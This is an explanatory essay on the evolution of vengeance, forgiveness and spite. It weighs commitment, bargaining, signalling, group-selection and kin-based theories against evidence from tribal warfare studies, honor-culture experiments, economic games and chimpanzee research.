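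None of these experiments isolates how much a person gains from being known to retaliate, often because the design rules it out. Nikiforakis gave players new identity numbers every round so that nobody could build a reputation. Engelmann and Nikiforakis let players keep their numbers in the condition with unlimited retaliation, which makes it the closest to a setting where people know who tends to retaliate. The average player in that condition did not clearly gain, but the study compared whole groups, not the hot-tempered members with the mild ones.

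We can't just assume that the unmeasured benefit is large enough to make up the difference, because the same assumption could defend any losing habit. A proper test would let some players become known for retaliating and others for letting things go, then compare the two groups' total earnings when both play with the same mix of partners.

### Killers and their children

Field studies can measure something closer to fitness. *Life Histories, Blood Revenge, and Warfare in a Tribal Population*, a 1988 paper by the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon, describes 12 villages of the Yanomamö, who live in the forests of Venezuela and Brazil. Violence caused about 30% of deaths among adult men in the region, and revenge was the reason people most often gave for a raid. A man who has killed must undergo a purification ritual, after which others call him an *unokai*. Chagnon compared 137 *unokai* with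 243 men who were not.

| Age | Children, killers | Children, others | Wives, killers | Wives, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–24 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| 25–30 | 1.57 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| 31–40 | 2.83 | 2.02 | 1.14 | 0.97 |
| 41 and over | 6.99 | 4.19 | 2.09 | 1.17 |

The killers averaged 4.9 children and the other men 1.6, a ratio of three to one that popular accounts often repeat. Much of that gap is due to age, since over half of the killers were in the oldest group, compared with fewer than a fifth of the other men. If the other men had matched the killers' distribution across the four age groups, they would have averaged about 3.0 children.

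The anthropologist Douglas Fry thinks that even this overstates the advantage, because the oldest group spans about 33 years and the killers in it may be older than the rest. In an exchange with Chagnon reproduced in Natural Born Nonkillers' *The discussion* (2011), Fry attributes 56% of the original advantage to age alone, and calculates that allowing for headmen as well could remove it entirely. Chagnon objected that Fry's method assumes ages are evenly spread within each group, and that his own age estimates were too rough to support that assumption.

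The argument about headmen is harder to resolve because nobody has shown whether the killing or the headmanship comes first. According to Traditions of Conflict's *Yanomami Warfare*, 12 of the 13 headmen in the sample were killers. If killing helps a man become headman, excluding headmen from the comparison hides part of what he gains by killing. But if men become headmen because they have many relatives, and then lead raids, it is right to exclude them.

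The count is also in doubt. Singing to the Plants (2009) points out that a man might go through the ritual after "killing" someone by sorcery, and that the figures omit children whose fathers had died. If many men had died trying to kill, that omission would make killing look more advantageous than it was. Chagnon thought this unlikely because most of the men killed recently had been young, but he did not have their histories.

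Even a solid reproductive advantage for killers would not show that vengefulness deters aggression. Killers had lost about as many close relatives to violence as other men had. Chagnon suggests that this comparison might hide a real effect, because a man's relatives are scattered over several villages and his reputation protects all his kin nearby, including those who never fight. He also describes a village whose headman was killed by raiders in 1965. For about a year the villagers were too demoralised to retaliate, and neighbouring men seduced or seized their women, correctly expecting no response. The theory predicts such harassment, but this is only one case. Chagnon traced the killers' extra children mainly to extra wives, whom they took by force or won through esteem, and men can gain in both ways without deterring anyone.

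The Waorani of Ecuador fought even more than the Yanomamö. Stephen Beckerman and his colleagues (2009) collected the life histories of 95 Waorani warriors, including men who had died, and counted raids instead of relying on a ritual title. The more aggressive men had no more wives than milder men, and fewer of their children lived to reproductive age, according to Penn State's *Warriors do not always get the girl*. *When cooperation begets cooperation* reports that two men took part in or provoked the great majority of the raids, and that both died in revenge attacks.

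Beckerman's team suggest that the difference arose because Yanomamö wars had quiet periods in which a successful warrior could marry and raise children, while the Waorani had no custom of stopping once the deaths were roughly even. The Waorani might attack over something that had happened in their grandparents' time. Beckerman thinks they were well on the way to wiping themselves out when missionaries arrived in 1958.

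Nearly all Waorani men of that generation had lived with raiding, so the study compares more vengeance with less and offers little evidence about men who never retaliated. Its findings fit Friedman and Singh's result that the best temper is one just strong enough to deter. Choosing one's fights seems to matter too. Traditions of Conflict reports that among the Nyangatom, East African herders, men who joined low-risk stealth raids had more children, but men who joined large open battles did not.

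### Herds, hills and distant courts

In 1987 Chagnon met a young Yanomamö man who had trained as a nurse in the territorial capital and learned about police there. The man had urged the governor to send law and police to the villages so that his people could stop fighting wars of revenge. He evidently saw vengeance as something people need when nobody else will protect them.

Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen build on the same idea in *Culture of Honor* (1996), where they argue that a reputation for violence is worth most to people whose wealth is easy to steal and who cannot count on the state. A herd, unlike a field, can be stolen in one night. A herder far from any court who lets one theft pass may soon suffer others, so he has reason to answer even small slights. Nisbett and Cohen trace the high rate of killings over arguments among white men in the American South to herding people from the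 fringes of Britain who settled there when the law was weak. Southern rates were not similarly high for killings during robberies and other crimes, which suggests that sensitivity to insult was responsible.

Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues (1996) tested this sensitivity on male students in Michigan, some from the South and some from the North. An accomplice bumped into some of them in a corridor and swore at them. A large man then walked straight towards each student. Southerners who hadn't been insulted stepped aside when he was about nine feet away, but those who had been insulted waited until about three feet. The insult made little difference to when northerners stepped aside.

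None of these students had a herd to guard. The disposition had apparently outlasted the conditions that made it useful, and in a place with working courts its main effect may be fatal quarrels. Nisbett and Cohen's evidence is also only indirect on whether retaliators end up better off overall. They show where people are touchy and give a good reason why touchiness would once have been an advantage there, but nobody compared the herds of fierce and mild herders.

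### Who wants a vengeful partner?

Herders also need people to trade with and marry, who may prefer someone milder. In the four-euro game, a responder who insists on an equal split gets twice as much per deal as an easygoing one, so she earns more overall only if she finds more than half as many partners as the easygoing one does. Akdeniz and van Veelen note that commitment can also work on partners who can't choose whom they deal with. A tough bargainer keeps her full advantage with these partners.

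Honest partners also have a reason to avoid avengers. In Friedman and Singh's model, cooperating earns a person 1 per meeting. If he always means to cooperate but fails by accident 5% of the time, an avenger who inflicts harm of 4 will reduce his expected payoff by 0.2 per meeting. He would do better with someone who punishes less harshly, if he could find such a person willing to trust him.

It is less clear how people respond to retaliators when they can leave. Fry mentions that Yanomamö villages sometimes moved away from aggressive neighbours. The aggressors gained if the villages that left were dangerous, but lost if those villages might have become allies. In an experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006), most participants at first avoided a group in which members could punish one another, but nearly all had joined it by the end, once they saw that its members earned more.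 But they were choosing a set of rules, and might have been warier of a particular person with a reputation for revenge.

On this evidence, it is believable that vengefulness benefits a herder whose neighbours know his temper, cannot easily move away and have no court to take him to. It is much less believable that it benefits people who deal mostly with strangers, can call the police and have plenty of other partners to choose from. Such people would more often do well to stop cooperating with whoever has cheated them, as Dreber's winners did.

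## Is credible punishment what anger evolved for?

People who stop dealing with a cheat avoid most of the effort and risk of revenge, yet they often want revenge as well. The commitment theory explains this by saying that being known for a temper deterred others from wronging our ancestors. Rival theories also treat anger as an evolved drive to retaliate, but they differ on how it benefited our ancestors. Perhaps offenders learned from being punished, anger won better terms in everyday dealings, punishers earned other people's trust, or groups with punishers outlasted groups without them.

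### Teaching offenders what to expect

In *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness* (2013), the psychologists McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak proposed that humans have an evolved system for revenge whose function is deterrence. They describe what revenge changes as a "welfare tradeoff ratio", an idea from John Tooby and colleagues, which measures how much weight one person gives to another's interests. If Smith's ratio towards Jones is 1:2, Smith counts Jones's welfare half as much as his own, so he would make Jones lose up to $2 to gain $1 himself. If the ratio is zero, Smith would make Jones lose any amount for the smallest gain, and if it is negative, he would pay to hurt Jones.

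Smith has two such ratios towards Jones. His monitored ratio guides his behavior when Jones might find out and respond, and his intrinsic ratio guides it when Jones can't. The difference explains how someone can be careful around a colleague he fears and then criticize him in private. Revenge is meant to raise an offender's monitored ratio, so it makes him more wary of his victim without making him like the victim more.

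Suppose Smith gains 2 by making Jones lose 1, and Jones retaliates by making Smith lose 3. Smith now wishes he had left Jones alone, but he will behave differently next time only if he infers that Jones would retaliate again, and nothing forces Jones to. McCullough and colleagues recognise this as the problem that Frank and Hirshleifer raised, so their account partly depends on the commitment theory. The main difference is that Jones's temper need not show in his face before the first offence, because Smith and any onlookers learn about it from the retaliation. But revenge is then useful only if Smith or the onlookers will have another chance to wrong Jones.

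Some evidence suggests that people respond to such prospects. In an experiment by Diamond (1977), an accomplice harshly criticised male students' essays, and a day later the students could give the critic what they believed were electric shocks. Those who expected to swap places with him afterwards gave weaker shocks. Felson (1982) found that an argument between two men in the street is twice as likely to turn violent when a third person is present. We would expect this if men fight partly to impress onlookers, although a third person might also join in or egg them on.

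Revenge can also destroy a relationship that was worth keeping. McCullough and colleagues therefore propose a second system, for forgiveness, which restrains revenge and instead leads the victim to try to raise the offender's intrinsic ratio, for instance by reminding him of past favours. Whether the victim takes revenge or forgives should depend on how likely the offender is to offend again and how much the victim still stands to gain from him. In one of their studies, which followed people for 100 days after someone had hurt them, those who valued the relationship more forgave faster. This held even after the researchers controlled for how painful the offence was and whether the offender had apologised.

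In a commentary published with the paper, McCoy and Shackelford doubt that sincere forgiveness could have evolved. They argue that the victim's loss is certain while the benefits of forgiving are only probable, so a victim would do better to pretend to forgive and wait for a chance to take revenge. But the victim has already suffered the loss and can't recover it by refusing to forgive, so it shouldn't count against forgiving. They argue more convincingly that forgiveness invites repeat offences.

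### Haggling, signalling and the good of the group

Sell, Tooby and Cosmides (2009) see anger as a bargaining tactic. Angry people threaten to do harm or withhold benefits until the other person gives more weight to their own interests. Anger should therefore come more easily to people who can do more harm or offer more benefits. They found that stronger men were more prone to anger, had got their way more often in conflicts, and believed more strongly that aggression is useful. Among women, attractiveness predicted these things and strength did not.

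Sell's commentary on McCullough and colleagues distinguishes anger from hatred. Anger is a demand for better treatment, so it should end when the offender apologises and behaves better. Hatred is a response to someone whose existence is likely to keep causing harm, and its function is to weaken, isolate or kill that person. An apology from a hated enemy may only encourage further attacks on him. Hitting a man in his sleep makes sense as hatred but not as anger, since it doesn't show him that his attacker is formidable. Sell expects people too weak to win a confrontation to turn to hatred and wait for a chance to sabotage their enemy or gossip about him.

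The distinction complicates the commitment theory. Potegal, another commentator, cites surveys in which ordinary episodes of anger last half an hour or less. A threat to retaliate next week must then depend on something longer-lasting, such as hatred or brooding, which may show much less on the face.

Jordan and Rand first proposed that punishing selfishness makes people look trustworthy in a 2016 paper with Hoffman and Bloom. The signal is informative if the people who gain most from being trustworthy also lose less by punishing, so that untrustworthy people seldom find it worth imitating. In their experiments, people who punished selfishness towards a stranger won more trust than people who did not, and then behaved more honorably when trusted. The idea explains punishment by bystanders better than punishment by victims, because everyone can see that a victim has his own reasons to punish.

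Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson (2003) argued that punishment could evolve because it benefits groups, even if punishers do worse than others in the same group. Suppose that in a group of 100, each contributor to the common good gives up 1 unit of payoff per round, and a punisher also loses 0.1 for each free rider she punishes. She loses 2 more per round than a contributor who never punishes when there are 20 free riders, but only 0.1 more when there is one. A contributor is always 1 behind an unpunished free rider, however rare free riders are. Selection within the group therefore removes punishers only slowly once cooperation is common, and a fairly small advantage in competition with other groups can keep their numbers up.

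Such an advantage arises more easily if members of a group copy one another, because groups then differ more in behaviour than in genes. Akdeniz and van Veelen caution that competition between groups can cancel part of the benefit, which makes costly cooperation harder to evolve but not impossible.

### Strangers, marmots and wolves

Herbert Gintis, who developed the 2003 model with three colleagues, wrote the most forceful commentary on McCullough and colleagues, who had explained revenge on strangers as a misfiring of a system that evolved when most people would meet again. Gintis replies that people routinely distinguish those they will meet again from those they won't, and cooperate much more when their reputation is at stake. He thinks this ability would not have evolved unless our ancestors often had dealings that did not affect their reputations. Hunter-gatherers can act unseen, for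 instance by hiding a kill, and he cites evidence from ancient climates, causes of death and migration that they did not spend their lives among the same few people. In his view, people seek revenge only when someone has wronged them morally or broken a norm they absorbed from their community, not whenever they are hurt.

*Putting revenge and forgiveness in an evolutionary context* (McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak, 2012) compares revenge on strangers to the way yellow-bellied marmots in Colorado react to wolves. Farmers and ranchers wiped out the local wolves by the 1930s, but the marmots still stop feeding and run for cover when researchers show them a life-sized picture of one. Running gains them nothing now, but that doesn't suggest it evolved for some purpose other than escaping wolves. In the same way, McCullough and colleagues argue, people may take revenge on a stranger even when they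 know they are unlikely to meet him again.

The marmot example shows that a behaviour can outlast its usefulness, but it doesn't address Gintis's strongest argument, that people do notice the difference and act on it. The right comparison would be with marmots that recognised the picture as harmless and ran from it less often than from a wolf, but still sometimes ran. McCullough and colleagues left Gintis's evidence about ancestral groups for others to address.

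They have a better argument, which they mention only briefly. Delton and colleagues (2011) showed that generosity in one-off encounters can evolve if people are never sure that an encounter is one-off. The same could be true of revenge. Suppose a victim loses 3 points by retaliating, but retaliating would save them 50 if they met the offender again. Retaliating is then worthwhile whenever the chance of meeting again is above 6%. A person who thinks that chance is small but not negligible would retaliate, and would do so less often as it shrank.

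Akdeniz and van Veelen object to this reasoning in the case of cooperation. Someone unsure whether a partner will return can defect in the first round and start cooperating only if there is a second. But the objection is weaker for revenge, because a victim who retaliates only if the offender comes back has to suffer a second offence first.

### Is there a revenge system at all?

Holbrook, Fessler and Gervais accept that anger evolved to deter people who do harm, but see no need for a separate revenge system. They argue that anger could draw on abilities people use for many other purposes, such as guessing what others think, weighing costs and learning local norms. McCullough and colleagues reply that these abilities don't determine what a wronged person will do. Someone good at predicting other people's reactions might decide to cultivate a reputation for being unmoved by injury, or even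 pleased by it. Something else must make injured people want to retaliate, and deterrence would explain why they have that desire. Since Holbrook and colleagues already attribute the desire to anger, the dispute is largely about whether revenge has its own mental system, and little in the commitment theory depends on the answer.

Dellis and Spurrett suggest an even more general system that repays both kindness and injury. They would change their minds if evidence showed that a person can lose one ability and keep the other, for example if brain damage left a patient able to return favours but not blows. They also point out that a ratio doesn't determine how much revenge is enough. If only the ratio mattered, someone willing to pay $1 to make an enemy lose $10 should be just as willing to pay $1 million to make him lose $10 million. Ancient legal codes instead set definite penalties, such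 as the Old Testament's "eye for an eye".

That formula is also a little strange as a way to deter offenders. To deter an offender, a victim has to threaten a loss greater than what the offender stood to gain, which may be much less or much more than the victim lost. A vandal who breaks a $200 window for a moment's amusement might be deterred by a $20 fine. Beckerman, who studied the Waorani raids, offers another explanation. In many societies people speak of revenge as repaying a debt, and once the avengers have taken an equal amount, both sides can consider the matter closed and resume peaceful relations.

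Several other commentators object that avengers aren't thinking about deterrence. O'Connor and Adams cite studies in which people kept supporting the death penalty after seeing evidence that it does not deter. Yu found that people paid to reduce the earnings of a blameless partner whom a computer had favoured, and he suggests that revenge relieves the immediate pain of unfair treatment. McCullough and colleagues reply, as Frank could, that this describes the feeling without explaining why people evolved to have it. The reply is fair, but it means asking avengers about their motives can't show which evolutionary account is right.

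### Rats, territories and wars of attrition

The philosopher Wiegman, in *Payback without Bookkeeping*, thinks the urge to hit back is much older than McCullough and colleagues' theory allows. In their theory, an avenger must track how much others value him. This requires him to distinguish deliberate harm from accidents, because only deliberate harm reveals low regard. Researchers have found this ability in only a few species besides humans, so a revenge system that relied on it is unlikely to have existed before primates.

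Many other mammals nevertheless behave in ways that resemble payback. A male rat with an established territory will attack an unfamiliar male and try to bite his back, even if neither has fought before, while the intruder tries to flee or shield his back. If the intruder cannot escape, the resident may keep attacking for almost an hour, long after the intruder has stopped contesting the territory. Rats that lose one fight also tend to give way in the next, so the intruder has already been deterred. Wiegman concludes that the attacks are poorly designed for deterrence.

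The cage may partly explain this result. In the wild, a beaten intruder would run away, which would end the attack. A resident that evolved to keep biting until its rival was gone might be well adapted to deterring rivals that can escape.

Wiegman's alternative starts from a model called the war of attrition. Two animals want something worth 10 to each of them. Both sacrifice more the longer they hold out, and the one that holds out longer wins. No fixed limit is stable, because if every animal gave up at the same point, one that held out slightly longer would win every time. The stable strategy is to vary the limit unpredictably, so that the average animal is prepared to sacrifice 10. Each animal then wins half its contests, which is worth 5 per contest, but also sacrifices 5 per contest on average, so none of them gains anything overall. They would all do better to toss a coin, since each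 would still win half the time without sacrificing anything.

Ownership can replace the coin. If animals are owners in about half their contests and intruders in the other half, a convention that intruders give way gives everyone an average of 5. But the convention lasts only if owners will fight intruders who ignore it, and Wiegman proposes that payback began as this readiness to fight. Such fights protect the convention, which benefits the population, even though a particular owner may never recover what he loses in them.

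This is closer to the commitment theory than it looks. If costs rise steadily, the limits in the stable strategy exceed the value of the prize about 37% of the time. An owner who follows it is therefore sometimes prepared to lose more than he could win, as Frank says an angry person is. The important difference is that intruders only have to know who the owner is, not judge his temper. Ownership is hard to fake because a territory usually smells of the animal that lives there. A shared convention about who is in the right could make up for people's poor ability to read tempers from faces.

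Suing over a briefcase or avenging a brother is more complicated than defending a territory, and Wiegman attributes the more complicated parts of human revenge to learning and social norms. Aureli and Schaffner, who study monkeys, likewise think that emotions could largely drive retaliation without elaborate calculation, and they note that macaques sometimes retaliate against an aggressor's relatives. If they are right, retaliation is older than humanity. But a motive that first protected territories could still have grown stronger later in humans because it made their threats believable.

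### Why chimpanzees take low offers

Akdeniz and van Veelen are interested in what sets humans apart. Most models of how cooperation evolved use the prisoner's dilemma or a public goods game, and in these models cooperation succeeds mainly because players meet repeatedly or tend to interact with relatives. Humans are not unusual in either respect. Members of a hunter-gatherer band are about as closely related as members of a chimpanzee or gorilla group, and they don't interact more repeatedly.

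These models also produce the wrong kind of behaviour. Where relatives interact, selection favours people who care about others to a fixed degree, so that

utility = own payoff + r × the other's payoff

where r is how closely the two are related. Suppose a responder is offered 2 out of 10. Refusing destroys her own 2 and the proposer's 8, so she will accept if r is zero or positive. She refuses only if r is below −0.25, which means that she actively wants the other person to lose. But someone like that would never return money in a trust game, and many people do.

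Economists often explain refusals by inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes. A responder who is behind then has

utility = own money − α × the proposer's lead

where α measures how much she dislikes being behind. If α is two-thirds, an offer of 2 out of 10 is worth 2 − ⅔ × 6, or −2, so she would rather have nothing. She starts to accept at about 2.86. This formula fits the refusals well, but Akdeniz and van Veelen point out that models based on relatedness don't lead to it, because relatedness is the same whether a person is ahead or behind.

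Commitment explains both the refusals and the returned money. Akdeniz and van Veelen argue that it also explains why people care so much about sincerity. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a partner who cooperates out of calculation is as good as a devoted one as long as cooperation benefits him. The two differ when loyalty goes against his interests, so people want to know in advance whether a friend would stay loyal. They may judge a friend by what he would have done for them, even if he never had to do it.

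Chimpanzees live in groups broadly similar to those of humans but behave differently in the ultimatum game. In an experiment by Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007), one chimpanzee chose between two ways of dividing raisins, and another could accept the division or reject it, leaving both with nothing. Responders accepted nearly every offer that gave them anything, as selfish players would. Akdeniz and van Veelen suggest that humans came to differ because they make a living by planning ahead and working together. Someone who has already done his part of a joint task can be exploited by a partner who hasn't, so being known to keep promises and carry out threats became valuable.

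But chimpanzees do retaliate against others who steal their food, so they evidently have some capacity for costly revenge and don't use it on a stingy proposer. Perhaps they don't see a small share of the raisins as an offence. If so, humans may differ from them in what they count as a wrong. That difference could equally be due to norms, which are central to the account based on competition between groups. Akdeniz and van Veelen acknowledge that cultural group selection also points to something specific to humans. Their case against models of kinship and repetition is strong, but theories of revenge and bargaining also predict that people will refuse insulting offers.

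### Findings that separate the accounts

Much of the best-known evidence fits every account. Ericksen and Horton (1992) examined 186 societies and found that in 90% of them people either practised blood feuds or personal retaliation, or had formally outlawed these in favour of courts. All the theories predict that revenge will be widespread. Punishment in one-off games doesn't distinguish between them either. The commitment theory and the group account predict it directly, and the others can explain it as a misfiring. McCullough and colleagues concede that defenders of altruistic punishment could use the misfiring argument too.

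Physical strength is more informative. In Friedman and Singh's trust game, a temper deters others only if it is greater than what the person loses by inflicting one unit of harm. If a strong person loses 0.5 and a weak person loses 2, their tempers must exceed 0.5 and 2 respectively. A weak person with such a temper still does far better than a placid person if mistakes are rare and others can recognise her temper. Weak people should therefore have hotter tempers. Sell and colleagues found the opposite among men, as the bargaining theory predicts.

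The comparison is not quite fair, because the model assumes that nobody retaliates. A weak man who picks fights with strong ones may lose so much that he is better off giving up on deterrence. Strong men might also have learned from experience that anger works. Women are much weaker than men on average, but the research that McCullough and colleagues review found them no less prone to anger. The bargaining theory can explain this only if women have some other source of power, such as allies or benefits they can withhold.

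Comparing victims with bystanders helps to test the accounts based on signalling and group benefit. Carpenter and Matthews (2012) let players in a one-off public goods game punish members of their own group and of another group. About 90% never punished outsiders, and players spent roughly seven times as much on punishing low contributors in their own group as in the other. This suggests that people mostly punish those who have left them worse off, but it also fits the group-benefit account, which doesn't require people to police other groups. The Miami experiment is better evidence, because witnesses could see the same theft as the victims and hardly punished it. However, an earlier experiment by Carpenter and Matthews (2009) with repeated play found little difference between punishment by victims and by bystanders.

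An older finding is a problem for any theory in which a victim has to show that he is dangerous. Konečni's commentary reviews experiments from the 1960s and 1970s in which someone insulted the participants, who later had a chance to retaliate. Doob and Wood (1972) found that participants retaliated less if they had already seen somebody else hurt the offender. The offender learns nothing about his victim when a third person hurts him, so under both the revenge-system theory and the commitment theory, the victim should still want to retaliate himself. Participants behaved more as if they mainly wanted the offender to suffer. The Zurich punishers, however, spent more when the offender would find out, so people evidently also care what the offender learns.

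Forgiveness seems at first to favour McCullough and colleagues over Frank. People forgive more readily when an offender can no longer do harm or has convincingly changed, and in those cases revenge would do little to change his behaviour. Under the commitment theory, this readiness to forgive looks like a weakness, because if Smith knows that Jones forgives anyone who apologises, he can take the briefcase and apologise afterwards.

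But people don't forgive everyone who apologizes. They are more willing to forgive an offender who compensates them or exposes himself to retaliation, and in some societies enemies make peace by surrendering their weapons. In some studies, admitting guilt without offering compensation or showing remorse made forgiveness less likely. If Jones will forgive Smith only after Smith returns the briefcase and pays something extra, Smith gains nothing by stealing it, so Jones can be forgiving and still deter theft. Forgiveness on these terms fits both theories. Forgiveness would count against Frank's theory only if it let the offender keep his gains.

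## Where does spite fit in?

Revenge and forgiveness are both responses to a wrong, but spite doesn't need one. Spite can mean the wish to see another person lose, or any behaviour that harms both oneself and someone else. A vengeful Jones would leave Smith alone until the briefcase went missing, whereas a spiteful Jones might scratch Smith's car the day they met. The benefit to Jones is harder to see in the case of spite, and the two best-known biological explanations don't involve making threats believable.

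### Harm that needs no threat

The biologist William Hamilton is best known for explaining why animals help their relatives. In 1970 he showed that the same reasoning can favour harm. By his rule, a behaviour spreads if

R × B > C

where C is what the actor loses, B is what the recipient gains, and R is how closely the two are related. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, explain that R compares the victim with the actor's other competitors. If the victim is less genetically similar to the actor than they are, R is negative. Harm makes B negative as well, so the product is positive. With R at −0.2, for example, an animal that gives up 1 to inflict a loss of 10 satisfies the rule, because −0.2 × −10 is 2. The victim's loss leaves more room for the actor's closer relatives.

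This works only if the harm falls mainly on less related individuals. Examples of spite are extraordinarily rare, according to *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, partly because it is hard to show that the actor gains nothing later.

Harming others can also benefit an animal in a small population, because its rivals lose more than it does. Suppose five animals each have 10 offspring, competing for a fixed number of places in the next generation. Each animal's success depends on its share of the 50 offspring, which is 20%. If one of them gives up 1 offspring to destroy 6 of a neighbour's, it has 9 of the remaining 43, or 20.9%. In a group of eleven, the same act would lower its share from 9.1% to 8.7%. To gain, an animal must destroy more offspring than the number it gives up multiplied by the number of other animals in the group. If it gives up 1,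 it must destroy more than 4 in a group of five and more than 10 in a group of eleven. Huck and Oechssler's lone avenger gained in much the same way.

The three bystanders in the group of five do even better. Their shares rise to 23.3% each, and they give up nothing.

Patel and colleagues argue that biologists should call this harm selfish, since the animal that inflicts it ends up with more surviving offspring. Earlier researchers called it spite because they measured relatedness against the whole population, including the actor, which makes each animal slightly negatively related to the others. Both methods predict the same behaviour. The animal gains even if no other animal expects the harm, so it does not need a reputation.

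### How spite can produce fair offers

*The evolution of fairness through spite* (Forber and Smead, 2014) showed that spite can make fair offers more common. In its ultimatum game, proposers offer either half the money or a tenth of it, and everyone plays both roles. One type of player makes low offers but rejects low offers from others. Modellers often ignore this type because selection normally eliminates it. Forber and Smead call it spiteful because in both roles it leaves the other player with as little as possible.

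The model then has players meet types unlike their own more often than they would by chance. Refusing a low offer takes 0.1 from the responder and 0.9 from the proposer. Spiteful players can therefore invade a population that makes and accepts low offers if the extra chance of meeting a different type is above 0.1/0.9, or about 11%.

In the simulated populations, 29% of offers ended up fair when meetings were random, and 61% did when the extra chance was 15%. At 15%, no population settled on making and accepting low offers. Most settled on a mixture that, by Forber and Smead's formula, was 54% spiteful players and 46% generous ones, who offer half and accept anything. The generous players survive because, when each player plays once in each role, two spiteful players get nothing from each other, while a generous player gets 0.6 from meeting a spiteful one. Raising the extra chance to 30%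 reduced fair offers to 44% because more of the population was spiteful.

Forber and Smead say that the threat of punishment does not maintain this mixture, since low offers and refusals are both common in it. Their distinction is subtle, because proposers who offer half still benefit from avoiding refusals. But nobody has to recognise a spiteful responder, whereas Frank's theory requires Smith to know something about Jones.

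Small groups create some of the required mixing automatically, because nobody plays against themselves. But this effect is large enough here only in groups of fewer than ten, according to Forber and Smead's formula. In *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks* (2021), Fulker, Forber and colleagues found that spite can also emerge as people's behaviour and network of contacts change together.

### Burning other people's money

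Experimenters have looked for spite by letting people destroy one another's earnings. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, put 116 people into groups of four, where they earned money by betting. Two members of each group also received extra money because their surnames came first in the alphabet. Everyone could then pay to destroy other players' money, at a price of 2 to 25 pence per pound, depending on the session. About 62.5% did so, and the average player lost nearly half their earnings.

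Much of this was probably not spite. Players who had received no gift mainly targeted the money that others had been given undeservedly. Some who had received gifts expected to be attacked, so they attacked first. One of them wrote, "I knew I was going to be fried by the other players".

*The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (Abbink and Sadrieh, 2008) tried to remove such motives. The experiment paid 40 students in Tilburg to evaluate magazine advertisements, with the same expected earnings for everyone. After each round, a student could destroy up to 80 cents of an anonymous partner's money, at no cost and for no material gain. In the open version, partners could see what had happened. In the hidden version, the experimenters also destroyed a random amount, so partners usually couldn't tell who was responsible.

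Students destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions in the open version and 39.4% in the hidden one. Students who had earned less did not destroy noticeably more, which counts against envy as the motive. In the open version, victims retaliated immediately and destruction soon became rare, but it rose sharply in the last round, when nobody could retaliate. The threat of vengeance seems to have limited spite.

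Fear may explain some of the hidden destruction. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews experiments that separate fear from malice by letting only one player do harm. In a game by Abbink and de Haan, players could pay to wipe out a partner's earnings and leave the partner unable to retaliate. The destruction rate was 77.8% when both players had this power, but nobody used it when only one did. Destruction rates in other one-sided experiments were 4%, 11% and 15.5%. So a minority of people seem to harm others without fear or provocation, but far fewer than the Tilburg figure suggests.

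Kimbrough and Reiss (2012), in *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, gave people repeated chances to harm strangers secretly and for free. Most either did no harm or did as much as they could, and most behaved consistently over time. This suggests that spite is a fairly stable trait of some people rather than a mild tendency in everyone.

Competition seems to make people more destructive. Jeon and Mago describe a study of herders in southern Namibia by Prediger and colleagues, in which 40% of those from areas with poor pasture paid to destroy a partner's money, compared with 23% from better areas. Even among herders who did not expect their partner to attack, the figures were 22% and 7%. We would expect this if harming others benefits people most when they compete with their neighbours, although poorer herders may differ in other ways.

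### Punishing the generous

In public goods games, some people pay to punish members who give more than they do, even though they profit from those contributions. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same game with 16 comparable groups of participants around the world. Some groups punished only low contributors, while others punished high contributors just as much. *Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment* lists Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich among the places where punishing high contributors was uncommon, and Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens among those where it was widespread.

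In some places, punishing the generous was common enough to cancel the increase in cooperation that punishment otherwise brings. Herrmann and colleagues also found more of this punishment in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. It is not a pure measure of spite, because some of it may be revenge by free riders who were punished and can guess that the high contributors were responsible.

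Refusals in the ultimatum game also have mixed motives. In *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014) looked at how people who refuse low offers divide money when they can choose the split. Some shared fairly, but others were spiteful and did not. This matters for the commitment theory because a refusal that looks like anger at unfairness may come from someone who dislikes the other player getting more.

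### Chimpanzees and the collapsing table

Jensen, Call and Tomasello, in *Chimpanzees are vengeful but not spiteful*, tested both motives in captive chimpanzees. A chimpanzee could pull a rope to collapse a table, which put the food on it out of everyone's reach. The chimpanzees almost never did this while eating from the table themselves. According to Live Science's *The Bright Side of Spite Revealed*, they did it 50% of the time when another chimpanzee had stolen the food by sliding the table away.

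To test for spite, a person moved one chimpanzee's food to another, so the first lost its meal through no fault of the second. Kenneally's *Simian crime and punishment* reports that chimpanzees in this situation collapsed the table about 30% of the time, as often as when the food was out of reach and nobody was eating it. They were apparently frustrated at missing the food, but seeing another chimpanzee enjoy it made no difference. In an earlier study, described in the Max Planck Society's *In spite of ourselves* (2006), chimpanzees could send food either to another chimpanzee or to an empty room, and their choices were neither altruistic nor spiteful.

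After a theft, the victim had already lost the food, so collapsing the table required only a tug on the rope. The experiment therefore shows a desire for revenge but provides little evidence of how much a chimpanzee would give up to get it. Still, the students in Tilburg could also do harm without giving anything up, and many harmed partners who had done nothing to them. If chimpanzees are a guide to our common ancestor, vengeance may be older than spite, and the two may have evolved for different reasons.

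### When spite makes others yield

Unprovoked spite can still work as a commitment in some situations. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve, but a crash is the worst outcome for both. Many disputes have the same structure. Suppose two people claim the same 10 units of money. If both yield, they get 5 each. If only one insists, she gets 8 and the other gets 2. If both insist, they fight and get nothing. A selfish person who expects the other to insist will yield, because 2 is better than 0.

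Now suppose one of them is spiteful, so that

utility = own payoff − s × the other's payoff

where s measures her spite. If the other person insists, yielding is worth 2 − 8s to her and fighting is worth 0. She therefore prefers to fight if s is above 0.25. She also prefers to insist if the other person yields. Anyone selfish who knows this will yield, so she gets 8 without a fight. Hatred isn't essential, since a person who simply didn't mind fighting would be just as hard to face down.

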